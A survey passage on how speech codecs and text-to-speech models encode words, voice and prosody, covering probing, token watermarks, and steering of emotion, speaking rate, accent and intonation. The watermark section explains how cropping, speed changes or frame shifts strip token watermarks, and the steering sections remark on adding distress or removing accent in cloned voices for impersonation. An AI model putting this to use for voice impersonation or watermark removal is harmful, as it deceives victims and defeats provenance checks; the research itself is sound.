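Level 0 tokens also differ from letters of an alphabet, in that each seems to represent a speech sound in a particular context, such as a "t" between two vowels. In the two TIMIT sentences, a token occurred with the same phone 89 per cent of the time on average, but each phone was spread over about six tokens, and most phones had different tokens in the two sentences. A token also often covers more than one sound. In the earlier study's TIMIT data, about 36 per cent of Mimi's frames contained two different phones.

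### Words first, then voice, then style?

*Interpy experiments on Qwen3-TTS*, an informal post by David Africa, proposes a simple map of the 16 levels in Qwen3-TTS's codec, in which level 0 holds the words, levels 1 and 2 hold the speaker's identity, and levels 3 to 15 hold prosody, style and acoustic texture.

Africa encoded five clips from each of ten speakers and trained a classifier to identify the speaker from one level at a time. The classifier scored about 10 per cent on level 0, which is chance, about 30 per cent on level 1, and similarly on level 2. Later levels added little. When Africa swapped levels 1 and 2 between speakers, the speaker embedding moved about 80 per cent of the way to the other speaker. Swapping level 0 mainly changed the words.

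The result for level 0 differs from what Huang and colleagues found in Mimi, where the words stayed with the later levels. Qwen's codec follows Mimi's design, but Alibaba trained it separately, so both results may be right. Fifty clips are too few to be sure.

The TIMIT recordings give some support for placing the voice in the early acoustic levels. Speech in these recordings used 858 different tokens at Mimi's level 1, and 265 of them (31 per cent) occurred only in men's speech or only in women's. The share was 22 per cent at level 2, 9 per cent at level 0 and 6 per cent at level 7. Some rare tokens will be exclusive to one sex by chance, but this should happen less at level 1, where the average token occurred more often. The difference may reflect pitch as much as timbre, since women's voices are usually higher.

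The claim about style is weaker because none of Africa's experiments on the codec measured prosody at levels 3 to 15. The map assigns prosody to these levels by elimination, once the words and the speaker are accounted for. In Mimi, levels 1 to 3 best predicted duration and glissando, and levels 0 to 3 best predicted pitch. The map assigns most of these levels to words and voice.

That ranking has a weakness too, because it may understate how much prosody the deep levels hold. The altered syllable used 27 different tokens at level 0 and 823 at level 7, so the classifier saw far fewer examples of each token at the deeper levels. The score used to rank the levels also penalizes any input with many possible values.

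Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, avoided the problem by decoding the tokens and classifying the sound. They took 17 codecs and rebuilt recordings from the first codebook alone, then from the first two, and so on up to the full set. Existing classifiers judged each version for sex, age, accent, voice quality, emotion, fluency, and sounds such as laughter and coughing. The team then checked how often each judgement matched the one for the original recording, using Cohen's kappa,

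$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. This corrects for the fact that two guesses about sex agree by luck more often than two guesses among sixteen accents. They also reweighted the recordings to allow for differences in the classifiers' accuracy. The depth of a trait is the point at which kappa reaches 90 per cent of its value with all *K* codebooks:

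$$d = \min\left\{\frac{k-1}{K-1} : \kappa(k) \ge 0.9\,\kappa(K)\right\}.$$

In a codec with eight codebooks, a trait that reaches this threshold at the third has a depth of 2/7, or 0.29.

On average across the codecs, sex needed the fewest codebooks, followed by fluency, then emotion, accent and non-verbal sounds. Age and voice quality needed the most. This order doesn't fit the map, because sex, age and voice quality are all part of a person's voice, yet sex needed fewer codebooks than emotion while age and voice quality needed more.

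The depth needed also varied widely within traits. Laughter reached the threshold at about 20 per cent of the full depth, but coughs and sneezes needed 50 to 60 per cent. Anger, sadness and happiness appeared earlier than fear, surprise and disgust. Lee, Feng and colleagues suggest this is because the codecs learned from more examples of the common emotions. Within prosody, a singsong delivery appeared early and a staccato one late.

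These depths are enough for a classifier but may not be enough for a listener. If a rebuilt voice kept its pitch but lost its timbre, the classifier might still label it female when a listener would no longer recognise it as the same kind of voice. A codec can also reach 90 per cent of its final agreement early because its final agreement is poor. The tests also used different recordings, with 600 clips from 10 speakers for emotion and 13,076 clips from 63 speakers for voice quality. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact position of any trait, and it is hard to reconcile with a map that assigns one kind of information to each level.

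### Prosody in semantic tokens

In designs like CosyVoice 2, the speech-token model predicts only semantic tokens. If those tokens contained no prosody, the model could influence tone only through its choice of sounds and their timing.

Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, tested semantic tokens made by clustering the internal features of four speech models, including HuBERT. They used signal processing to raise a single word's pitch by 15 per cent or make the word louder, leaving everything else unchanged, and counted how many of the word's tokens changed. With 2,000 clusters taken from HuBERT's tenth layer, the pitch change altered 9.4 per cent of the word's tokens. When different people read the same sentence, about 56 per cent of the tokens differed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because different readers also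 vary in timing and pronunciation, but prosody clearly affects the tokens.

In three of the four models, the tokens responded more when one word changed than when the whole sentence changed by the same factor. Making an entire sentence louder had almost no effect. The tokens therefore reflect how a word stands out from its neighbours, not its absolute pitch or loudness. That is useful for conveying emphasis, but less so for telling a quiet speaker from a loud one. The fourth model, emotion2vec, was trained partly to represent the emotion of whole utterances and responded more to changes across the whole sentence.

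When Onda and colleagues formed the clusters from emotional speech instead of audiobooks, the share of HuBERT tokens that changed with pitch rose from 9.4 to 11.0 per cent. The tokens also became more sensitive to differences between speakers. In one case, averaging the features over nine or eleven neighbouring frames made the tokens more sensitive to prosody and less sensitive to the speaker. This may be because prosody unfolds over longer stretches than single speech sounds.

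A token can change with pitch without encoding what the pitch is. Huang and colleagues tested more directly for pitch information by training a small transformer to predict the pitch contour from the most linguistic token level of several codecs. Its predictions correlated with the real contour at 0.46 for Mimi, 0.57 for SpeechTokenizer and 0.75 for the 25-token-per-second version of Kanade. Mimi's "semantic" level therefore contains a rough outline of the intonation.

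### Codecs designed to separate voice from content

Kanade separates the two by encoding them differently. It uses features from WavLM, the speech model that also guided the training of Mimi's level 0. Features from WavLM's middle layers pass through a narrow bottleneck to become the tokens, while those from its first two layers become a single vector for the whole recording. Because the tokens can hold little information, training leads the model to encode the constant qualities of the voice in the vector.

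Huang and colleagues tested whether this second route was necessary by training a version without it. The word error rate of the rebuilt speech rose from 3.5 to 6.1 per cent, and the correlation between its pitch contour and the original's fell from 0.84 to 0.66. The tokens now had to encode the voice as well, which left less capacity for words and intonation.

They also repeated the Mimi swap with other codecs, taking the content tokens from the first recording and everything else from the second. Listeners rated how similar the result sounded to the second voice, out of 100. A codec that separates content from everything else well makes few word errors and scores high on the other two measures.

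| Codec | Word error rate (%) | Pitch correlation with first recording | Similarity to second voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimi | 120.3 | 0.21 | 81.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 74.7 | 0.20 | 35.0 |
| FACodec | 0.7 | 0.79 | 62.6 |
| BiCodec | 1.2 | 0.61 | 71.4 |
| Kanade (25 tokens a second) | 0.7 | 0.71 | 77.1 |

Mimi has the highest voice similarity because its output is close to a copy of the second recording. FACodec has the opposite problem because its content tokens carry much of the first speaker's voice. SpeechTokenizer loses both the words and the voice, partly because of how the test works. Its later levels encode the error left by its first level, and corrections computed for one recording fit poorly when added to another.

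Kanade still combines speech sounds and prosody in one stream of tokens. Aihara, Masuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations*, went further and built a codec with separate codes for content, prosody and speaker. They also start from WavLM's features, *W*. They replace each frame with the nearest of 1,000 fixed cluster centres, *C*, and treat the result as the content. The remainder is *R* = *W* − *C*. Its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over the whole recording describe the speaker, and what is left,

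$$P = \frac{R - \mu(R)}{\sigma(R)},$$

stands for prosody. When they replaced the speaker code with another person's, the word error rate was 2.6 per cent, and the pitch contour correlated with the original at 0.76.

In this codec, "prosody" means whatever changes over time and isn't captured by the cluster centres. It may include fine details of pronunciation or background noise as well as intonation. The experiment gives a rough idea of how much information is needed to encode a voice. A speaker-recognition system had an error rate of 12.1 per cent on the converted speech when the speaker code used 160 bits, and 5.6 per cent when it used 1,280 bits, about the same as when the speaker vector was not quantised.

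Prosody codes can be much easier to read if the codec doesn't have to store anything else. Karapiperis, Ellinas and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Disentanglement in a Phoneme-Level Speech Codec for Prosody Modeling*, gave their model the text, the timing of each speech sound and the speaker's identity separately, so the tokens only had to encode the remaining information. Two directions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation between the codebook vectors. Moving along one raised the pitch, and moving along the other changed the loudness.

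The codes were also relative to the speaker. Using one code for every sound in a sentence gave an average pitch of 90 hertz in one voice and 160 hertz in another. A code from the other end of the range gave 172 and 288 hertz. These codes are close to the "pitch tokens" that nobody has found in Mimi, but they come from a model trained on only four voices, and such a codec can't tokenise a recording without a transcript.

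### Why tokens change when speech is encoded again

Someone who has only a recording of a voice model's output can re-encode it with the same codec, but will not recover exactly the tokens the model chose, because the codec's encoder and decoder are separate networks and neither exactly reverses the other.

The toy codebooks from earlier show how a small error can change both tokens while barely changing the sound. The value 0.74, coded as 0.5 plus 0.2, decodes to 0.7. If converting to sound and back adds an error of 0.06, the encoder receives 0.76 and codes it as 1 plus −0.2.

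In these substitutions, one of a few similar-sounding tokens usually replaces the original. A probe that treats tokens as unrelated labels does not account for this similarity.

### Watermarks in the tokens

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a company recognise speech generated by its own model, which could help expose an impersonation. In the most common scheme for tokens, a secret key selects a set of favoured tokens from the codebook, and the software makes them slightly more likely during generation. A detector with the key encodes a suspect recording and counts the favoured tokens.

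When tokens change on the way, the count drifts back towards chance. Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, derive the expected score, in standard deviations above what ordinary speech would give:

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{g-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}\;r^{\,h+1}.$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *γ* is the share of the codebook on the favoured list, *g* is the share of the model's output tokens that are on that list, and *r* is the probability that a token survives re-encoding. Some schemes choose a new list at each step from the previous *h* tokens, so those tokens must survive as well. If 60 per cent of tokens survive, a fixed list keeps 60 per cent of the signal, but a list that depends on two earlier tokens keeps 22 per cent (0.6<sup>3</sup>).

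Milis and colleagues proposed grouping the tokens that a codec tends to confuse and favouring whole groups, so that a substitution within a group does not weaken the watermark. They reported that on Moshi this lowered the logarithmic average of the probability of a chance match from about 10<sup>−8</sup> to about 10<sup>−42</sup>. These figures are not reliable as false-alarm rates. In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026) found that at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method flagged almost all of Moshi's unwatermarked answers, and Milis's team confirmed this.

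Lee, Jeong and Liu's own method, Redwing, gives every token a number, with similar numbers for tokens that often replace each other. The key determines whether the software favours high or low numbers at each frame, and the detector checks whether the recovered tokens follow that sequence. They set the detector's threshold so that 1 per cent of real unwatermarked answers would trigger it. After eight rounds of encoding and decoding with Mimi, Redwing still identified 80.7 per cent of Moshi's watermarked answers, compared with 8.3 per cent for the favoured-list scheme. The two methods reduced speech quality by about the same amount. Almost all the watermarks that a separate network added to the finished audio disappeared after one round.

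Redwing fails under simpler edits. Cropping a recording, changing its speed or shifting it by a fraction of a frame moves the boundaries between frames, which removes most of the watermark. The watermark is also difficult to detect in short clips. Of the 116 answers that the detector missed after eight rounds, 72 lasted four seconds or less. Watermarks added to the finished audio survive shifts and cropping, so Lee, Jeong and Liu suggest using both kinds. Neither kind would stop someone from running a downloaded model without the watermark.

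### What a probe can and cannot establish

For tokens *T* and a property *Y* such as pitch, any probe gives a lower bound on the information present:

$$I(T;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \text{(the probe's average cross-entropy loss)},$$

provided the loss comes from recordings outside its training data. The right-hand side grows as the probe improves, but it never exceeds the information that is really there. A poor probe therefore gives a low bound and leaves the true amount open. This is why Sadok and colleagues could see no pitch in SpeechTokenizer's individual tokens and then recover it with a stronger network.

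A probe can also succeed by using a shortcut. A probe for emotion may respond to loudness, and a probe for the speaker may respond to the microphone if each person recorded in a different room. Testing on new speakers and recording conditions rules out some shortcuts. Changing one property artificially, as in the 1,029 versions of "He arrived on time", rules out more, but the result may not hold for natural speech.

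Testing whether the decoder uses the information requires changing the tokens and measuring the sound. With the altered sentences, one could take two versions that have the same timing but different pitches, swap one level of tokens between them, and measure the pitch of the decoded speech. If swapping level 2 changed the pitch and swapping level 6 did not, that would be much better evidence of where Mimi encodes pitch than any ranking of classifier inputs. Some combinations of levels would be unlike anything in the decoder's training data, so the test would also need to check that the output still sounded like speech.

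Even a clear result would show only which codec tokens make a voice sound high or angry, not why the speech-token model chose them. Diwan and colleagues found that a direction inside such a model can work well for a probe but have almost no effect on the speech.

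## Changing emotion, pace and accent by steering

Researchers have changed how a voice model speaks by adding a fixed vector to its activations, without retraining it. They have used this method to make the voice angrier, slow it down, remove a foreign accent and turn statements into questions.

### Building a steering vector

Suppose researchers run *n* angry recordings through a speech-token model, then *n* neutral recordings of the same people reading the same sentences. They save the activation *h* at one layer each time. The steering vector for anger is the difference between the two means:

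$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{angry}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{neutral}}.$$

The matching matters because an activation also reflects the words and the speaker. If these contributions add up, so that *h* = words + speaker + emotion + noise, the words and speakers cancel in the subtraction and the noise averages out, leaving only the difference between anger and neutrality. If they interact, for example because anger changes one speaker's activations differently from another's, the vector is an average that may suit neither speaker.

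As the model speaks, software adds a multiple *α* of the vector to the activation at that layer, then rescales the result to its original length:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v, \qquad h' = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert \tilde h\rVert}\,\tilde h.$$

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Two neutral recordings give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2). Two angry recordings give (5, 4) and (7, 5), with a mean of (6, 4.5). The steering vector is the angry mean minus the neutral mean, or (1, 2.5). While the model speaks a new sentence, its activation is (4, 3), which has length 5. With *α* = 2, adding twice the steering vector gives (6, 8), which has length 10. Halving this restores the original length and gives (3, 4).

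The first number fell from 4 to 3 even though adding the steering vector, without rescaling, would raise it. Rescaling keeps the length fixed, so the activation turns towards *v* and everything else in it shrinks. At very large *α* the result approaches (1.86, 4.64), which points exactly along *v* and keeps nothing of the original activation except its length. This helps explain why strong steering garbles speech.

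### Steering the flow-matching decoder

In a two-stage system such as CosyVoice 2, the speech-token model and the flow-matching decoder both receive the reference recording, so either could set the emotion. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered the flow-matching network in *EmoSteer-TTS*. They used 6,900 neutral and emotional recordings and computed the difference in means between the two groups at each position in the generated speech. They then tried each position's vector separately, scored how emotional the output sounded with the classifier emotion2vec, and combined the 200 best vectors into one.

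This vector raised the similarity between real emotional speech and the output of F5-TTS, a text-to-speech system, from 0.055 to 0.275. These scores are averaged over emotion2vec and a second model that had played no part in choosing the positions. Speaker similarity fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. F5-TTS builds its spectrogram in 32 steps. Steering the early steps had little effect, while steering the middle or late steps had more. Steering five layers spread through the network worked better than steering a block of neighbouring layers.

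A flow-matching network can therefore set the emotion, but in two of the three systems that Xie and colleagues tested, it was the only component that could. Those two, F5-TTS and E2-TTS, have no speech-token model, and their flow-matching networks turn text and reference audio directly into a spectrogram. Only CosyVoice 2 has both a speech-token model and a flow-matching network. It scored 0.275 with steering and 0.255 with a written instruction to sound emotional, but Xie and colleagues did not report its score without either. Their analysis of layers and steps used only F5-TTS.

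### Giving each stage a different recording

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoCoEmo* that the speech-token model is the main source of emotional prosody in two-stage systems. They tested this in CosyVoice 2 by giving the two stages different reference recordings while keeping the speaker and sentence the same. In one condition, the speech-token model received an emotional recording and the decoder a neutral one. In the other, they swapped the recordings.

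For each of 300 samples, they generated angry, sad, happy, surprised and neutral versions and compared the pitch contours of every pair. Their measure was the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2},$$

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between contours *x* and *y*, *s* is each contour's standard deviation and the bar marks its mean. Identical contours score 1. They did the same for energy, the physical measure of loudness. Low agreement means that changing the emotion of the recording changed the speech a lot.

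| Stage that received the emotional recording | F0 agreement | Energy agreement | Spread of speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-token model | 0.109 | 0.308 | 0.691 |
| Flow-matching decoder | 0.305 | 0.737 | 0.518 |

Emotion had more effect through the speech-token model on all three measures. Wang and colleagues infer that the decoder does not alter prosody and mainly renders acoustic detail. The energy figures fit that reading fairly well, but the pitch figures don't. Agreement among the five pitch contours was 0.305, when it would have been 1 if the decoder had no influence on pitch and nothing else varied.

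The decoder could produce a figure this low just by raising or lowering the whole voice. Take two contours with exactly the same shape, each with a standard deviation of 20 hertz, and suppose one is 40 hertz higher throughout. Their agreement is

$$\frac{2\times 20\times 20}{20^2+20^2+40^2} = \frac{800}{2400} \approx 0.33.$$

The speech-token model could then control how pitch rises and falls over the sentence, while the decoder sets the overall pitch, which is also part of prosody.

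Chance is another possible explanation. A speech-token model samples its tokens, so the same sentence comes out a little differently each time. CosyVoice 2 uses 25 tokens per second of speech, so the same tokens should always give speech of the same length. But the speaking rate varied even when only the decoder's recording changed, so Wang and colleagues probably sampled new tokens for each version.

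Comparing five versions of each sentence, made with neutral recordings at both stages, would show how much the decoder influences pitch. If their pitch contours also agreed at about 0.3, the decoder would have no detectable influence, while agreement at 0.8 would mean its influence was substantial. Wang and colleagues report no such baseline, so their test shows which stage influences pitch more but not how much the decoder does.

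They then steered the speech-token model. Emotion was easiest to detect with probes in layers 10 to 17 of the model's 24 layers, and steering worked best at layers 14 and 17. They aimed partly to produce speech whose tone conflicts with its words, such as "I'm fine" in a frustrated voice. For the sentences with the sharpest conflict, the classifier emotion2vec gave the intended emotion an average probability of 0.197 without steering, 0.436 with a written instruction and 0.504 with strong steering. The steered speech had a word error rate of 8.7 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for the instructed speech. Listeners rated only how natural the speech sounded, so the evidence that it conveyed the intended emotion comes from classifiers.

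Speaker similarity stayed at about 0.89. An impersonator who has downloaded the model's weights could therefore add distress to a cloned voice without making a speaker-recognition model less likely to match it to the real speaker.

### Comparing the two stages

*A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (Wang, Bailey and Dang, July 2026) compared the two stages of CosyVoice 2 by training probes to choose between five emotions, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. In the speech-token model, the best probe was 80 per cent accurate on speakers from its training data and 71 per cent accurate on new ones. In the decoder, the figures were 89 and 62 per cent. The decoder therefore contains plenty of information about emotion, but more of it is specific to the speaker. This fits the design of CosyVoice 2, where only the decoder receives a speaker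 embedding.

They also estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy. In the speech-token model, the estimate for all the emotions together was 0.84 higher than the average for a single emotion. In the decoder, it was 1.48 lower. They conclude that each emotion has its own directions in the speech-token model, while the emotions largely share directions in the decoder. They also call the speech-token model's emotional region low-dimensional, which is odd because they estimate about 28 dimensions for that model and about 13 for the decoder.

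To compare the effects of steering, they used recordings whose emotion listeners had disagreed about. If two of three listeners heard happiness and one heard sadness, the steering vector was two-thirds happiness and one-third sadness. The table gives results for CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech. "Order of emotions" is the correlation between the ranking of emotions in the steered speech and the listeners' ranking. The rows for steering both stages come from the fuller results in *CoCoEmo*.

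| Stage steered | Strength *α* | Probability of target emotions | Order of emotions | Speaker similarity | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.065 | – | 0.871 | 1.07 |
| Decoder | 2.0 | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.807 | 0.79 |
| Speech-token model | 5.0 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.870 | 0.78 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.832 | 1.32 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.152 | 0.143 | 0.770 | 6.54 |

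Steering the speech-token model or the decoder alone made the target emotions about equally strong, but steering the decoder also changed the voice. Steering both together gave the strongest emotion at a moderate strength, but a higher strength damaged the speech, and the word error rate reached 20.9 per cent on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. The combined tests used the same strength for both, although the speech-token model works best at a much higher strength than the decoder when each is steered alone. Setting the two strengths separately might work better.

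The comparison does not independently confirm *CoCoEmo*, because Wang, Bailey and Dang worked on both papers and the steering scores are the same in each. They conclude that steering the speech-token model gives better control over mixed emotions on both datasets, but they list decoder steering only at strengths of 1 and 2. *CoCoEmo* also includes a strength of 1.5, at which the decoder matched the speech-token model on IEMOCAP (0.216 against 0.215 for the order of emotions). The difference in speaker similarity is better supported, with scores of 0.869 for the decoder at that strength and 0.890 for the speech-token model.

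Almost all of this evidence comes from systems that read supplied text aloud. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) applies emotion steering to a full-duplex model, which can listen while it speaks. The paper mentions no earlier attempt to control emotion in such a model by editing its activations. Previous steering of full-duplex models, including Moshi, aimed to stop them missing the start of an interruption.

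### Learning the change instead of computing it

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, used training to find the change for each emotion. They added a small layer to the first version of CosyVoice, with one matrix *W<sub>e</sub>* for each emotion *e*:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\epsilon\,hW_e, \qquad \epsilon = 0.001.$$

The shift depends on *h*, so its direction can differ from one activation to the next. Training updated only these matrices, about 10 million parameters, and used recordings of ten English speakers in five emotional states.

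An emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.7 per cent of the original model's output and 74.3 per cent of EmoShift's. Tripling the strength of the learned shifts after training raised this to 75.9 per cent, but the word error rate rose from 7.9 to 11.6 per cent. Sadness and surprise became easier to recognise, while happiness became harder. Ten listeners rated EmoShift's emotional expressiveness at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the original model and 3.79 for a version with all 311 million parameters retrained. The tests used new sentences but the same speakers as in training, so the results don't show how well the learned shifts would work on a cloned voice from a new speaker.

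A learned shift also reveals less about the original model than a difference of means does, because training can result in any change that produces the right sound, including one the original model would never make.

### Speaking rate

Researchers can change a recording's speed without changing anything else about it, which they can't do with emotion. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) used ordinary audio software to make a slower and a faster copy of each of 500 recordings. The words, voice and pitch stayed the same, so the difference in mean activations between fast and slow copies should mostly represent speed.

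They tested two ways to use this direction. Let *v̂* be the direction scaled to length 1, *c* the mean activation for neutral speech, and *s*(*h*) = (*h* − *c*) · *v̂* the position of the current activation along the direction. With a step size *Δ* and a requested level *k*, the two rules are

$$\text{adding: } h \leftarrow h + k\Delta\,\hat v, \qquad \text{clamping: } h \leftarrow h + \big(k\Delta - s(h)\big)\hat v.$$

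If the activation is at 3 and the target is 4, adding 4 raises it to 7, while clamping sets it to 4. The difference grows as the model generates speech, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Once the speech is fast, the model tends to keep it fast, and adding the vector makes it even faster.

Verdini and colleagues asked three systems for very slow speech (*k* = −2). The table shows what happened to a 17-word sentence.

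| System | Words per second: unsteered | Adding | Clamping | Word error rate (%): unsteered | Adding | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.54 | 0.56 | 2.14 | 6.6 | 86.1 | 8.6 |
| MOSS-TTS | 3.48 | 0.67 | 2.05 | 13.5 | 40.6 | 9.1 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.44 | 2.13 | 2.46 | 7.3 | 55.3 | 16.2 |

With adding, Qwen3-TTS failed to stop in 92 per cent of attempts. But clamping is not always better. For a modest increase in speed, clamping gave CosyVoice 2 a word error rate of 17.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for adding, although adding fell slightly short of the requested speed.

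The experiment also shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where to steer. A probe could tell slow speech from fast almost perfectly at nearly every layer of all three systems, but steering had almost no effect in the early layers, worked best about halfway through, and weakened again towards the output. Verdini and colleagues therefore chose each layer by testing steering there. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for emotion in IndexTTS2. Emotion was easy to read from the early layers but hard to change by steering them, probably because the system also receives a separate emotion setting that overrides the change.

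The steered speech sounded at least as good as the model's normal speech stretched after recording. In 800 comparisons, 36 listeners preferred the steered version 48.2 per cent of the time and the stretched version 40.8 per cent, and heard no difference in the rest.

### Accent

A cloned voice usually keeps the accent of the reference recording. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, tried to remove a Mandarin Chinese accent from English speech generated by Qwen3-TTS. They computed a vector by subtracting the mean activation for four American speakers from the mean activation for four Chinese speakers. They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations during generation, with the usual rescaling.

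Each speaker has only one accent, so the vector could easily represent the individual speakers as well as the accent. To reduce this problem, Yang and Hansen randomly altered the pitch and resonances of most of the recordings before computing the means. This made each speaker's voice less consistent but left the accent largely intact.

Steering layer 15 of the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model reduced the share of output that a classifier labelled Chinese-accented from 83.9 to 9.5 per cent and raised the share labelled American from 1.1 to 88.7 per cent. For a more varied set of Chinese speakers not used to build the vector, the American share rose from 0 to 48.9 per cent and the word error rate fell from 56.4 to 32.4 per cent.

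Speaker similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.76, which could mean that the voice had changed or that the speaker-recognition model was reacting to the new accent. To separate these explanations, Yang and Hansen found the directions in the speaker embeddings that differed between accents and removed them. This reduced the fall from 0.08 to 0.06, so accent accounts for about a quarter of it. A speaker-recognition test accepted 84.3 per cent of the steered clips as the original speaker before this correction and 99.1 per cent after it. In the smaller model, a second recognition system accepted only 88.2 per cent after the correction, so the voice may have changed more in that model.

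The uncorrected figure may matter more for impersonation, because a friend can recognize a speaker partly by their accent.

### Turning statements into questions

In English, "It's Marilyn." and "It's Marilyn?" differ mainly in the melody of the last stressed word. *Steering Intonational Tunes in Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026) studies this contrast in CSM, which uses the Mimi codec with 32 levels, and in Fish Audio S2. Like Qwen3-TTS, both have a large backbone that predicts level 0 and a smaller depth model that predicts the rest.

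They generated 90 pairs of sentences with each system, identical except for a full stop or a question mark at the end. They then swapped tokens for the final word between the two sentences in each pair and measured how far the melody moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change to the other melody. In CSM, swapping level 0 scored 0.00 and swapping level 1 scored 0.23. Swapping levels 1 to 3 moved the melody about three-quarters of the way, and swapping levels 1 to 7 changed it as much as swapping all the levels above 0. This is direct evidence of where Mimi stores the melody, although it covers only one contrast in three short sentences.

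To find where the melody came from, Vigneaux and Cole reran the depth model with one of its two inputs taken from the other sentence. Swapping the backbone activations moved the melody by 0.98, while swapping the level 0 tokens moved it by 0.01. In S2 the figures were 0.91 and 0.11. The backbone therefore determines the melody, and the depth model converts it into tokens.

A steering vector made from the mean difference between questions and statements moved the melody about three-quarters of the way in both systems. A direction from a probe trained on the same activations moved it by only 0.05 in CSM and 0.14 in S2, even at its most effective strength. The two directions were fairly similar, with a cosine of about 0.66 in CSM. The probe direction may have had less effect because a probe gives less weight to activation values that also vary for other reasons, and the depth model may rely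 on those values.

Because this vector might represent only the punctuation mark, Vigneaux and Cole made a second one from recordings of people imitating rising and falling melodies, with no punctuation in the transcripts. When they applied it during generation, 56 to 72 per cent of recordings switched from a rising melody to a falling one or the reverse, depending on the system and direction. It worked about as well on speakers whose recordings they had not used to make it.

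The control was crude. Statements steered towards a question mostly ended on a high, level pitch, and only 11 per cent in CSM and 1 per cent in S2 had the rising pitch typical of an English question. Steering towards a statement also made the final word slightly hoarser. There was no listening test, so it is unclear how many of the steered statements people would hear as questions.

### Whether the model normally uses the direction

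If adding a vector makes speech angry, the vector is sufficient to produce anger in that setting. The model may still produce anger through a different mechanism when it receives an angry recording.

A better test would remove the direction while the model is imitating an angry speaker. If the anger disappeared and the rest of the speech survived, the model would probably have been relying on that direction. Xie and colleagues tried something close to this with their formula for erasing an emotion,

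$$x' = x - \beta\,(\hat s\cdot x)\,\hat s,$$

where *ŝ* is the steering vector scaled to length 1. They then rescaled *x*′ to the original length. The speech did become more neutral, but they used *β* = 2.5. Removing the direction exactly requires *β* = 1. At 2.5, an activation with 2 units of anger along *ŝ* ends up with 2 − 5 = −3 units before rescaling, so the formula steers the model away from anger as well as removing it. The result would look much the same if the model normally produced anger by some other route.

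The evidence is stronger for questions and statements. The vector from human imitations had a cosine similarity of 0.66 in CSM and 0.44 in S2 with the vector from punctuated text, far above the values for randomly shuffled labels. A question mark therefore moves the backbone's activations partly along a direction that also distinguishes rising from falling human speech. Swapping the whole activation changed the melody almost completely, but adding the punctuation vector moved it only three-quarters of the way and damaged the voice when it turned questions into statements. The model must therefore use more than that one direction to produce a question's melody.

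## Tracing emotion and timing through the network

Unlike steering, activation patching uses only values that the same model produced in another run. With a text model, researchers can judge the effect from a single answer. For example, *PatchLens* (2026) copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

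An emotional tone in speech extends over a long run of tokens and can't be heard until a decoder turns them into sound, so there is no single answer to check. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*, worked around this problem in IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech system that takes one recording for the voice and another for the emotion.

### Scoring emotion inside IndexTTS2

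Du and colleagues had IndexTTS2 speak 50 English sentences in one voice, using a neutral, an angry, a happy and a sad reference recording for each sentence. The system always chose the most probable token, without random sampling. They paired each emotional run with the neutral run of the same sentence.

They then devised two scores for how far a run had moved from neutral towards an emotion. For the codec trajectory score, they averaged the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) of all the speech tokens in a run. The average difference between the emotional and neutral runs gave a direction for each emotion. A run's score is the distance it has moved along that direction from its neutral partner. The late residual score works the same way, but with activations from the model's last layer in place of token embeddings. With *m*(*τ*) for either average in run *τ*, *n* for the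 neutral partner and *d̂* for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$\text{score}(\tau) = \big(m(\tau) - m(n)\big)\cdot \hat d.$$

A single direction fits some emotions better than others. The shifts in token embeddings for different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 for anger and 0.90 for sadness, but 0.76 for happiness.

### From the prefix to a few components

IndexTTS2 turns the emotion recording into a vector and places it in a prefix, ahead of the text and the speech tokens. Du and colleagues copied prefix activations from an emotional run into its neutral partner and calculated

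$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{patched}} - \text{score}_{\text{neutral}}}{\text{score}_{\text{emotional}} - \text{score}_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the patch reproduced the whole shift. The researchers also patched in the other direction, from neutral to emotional, to see how much of the shift disappeared.

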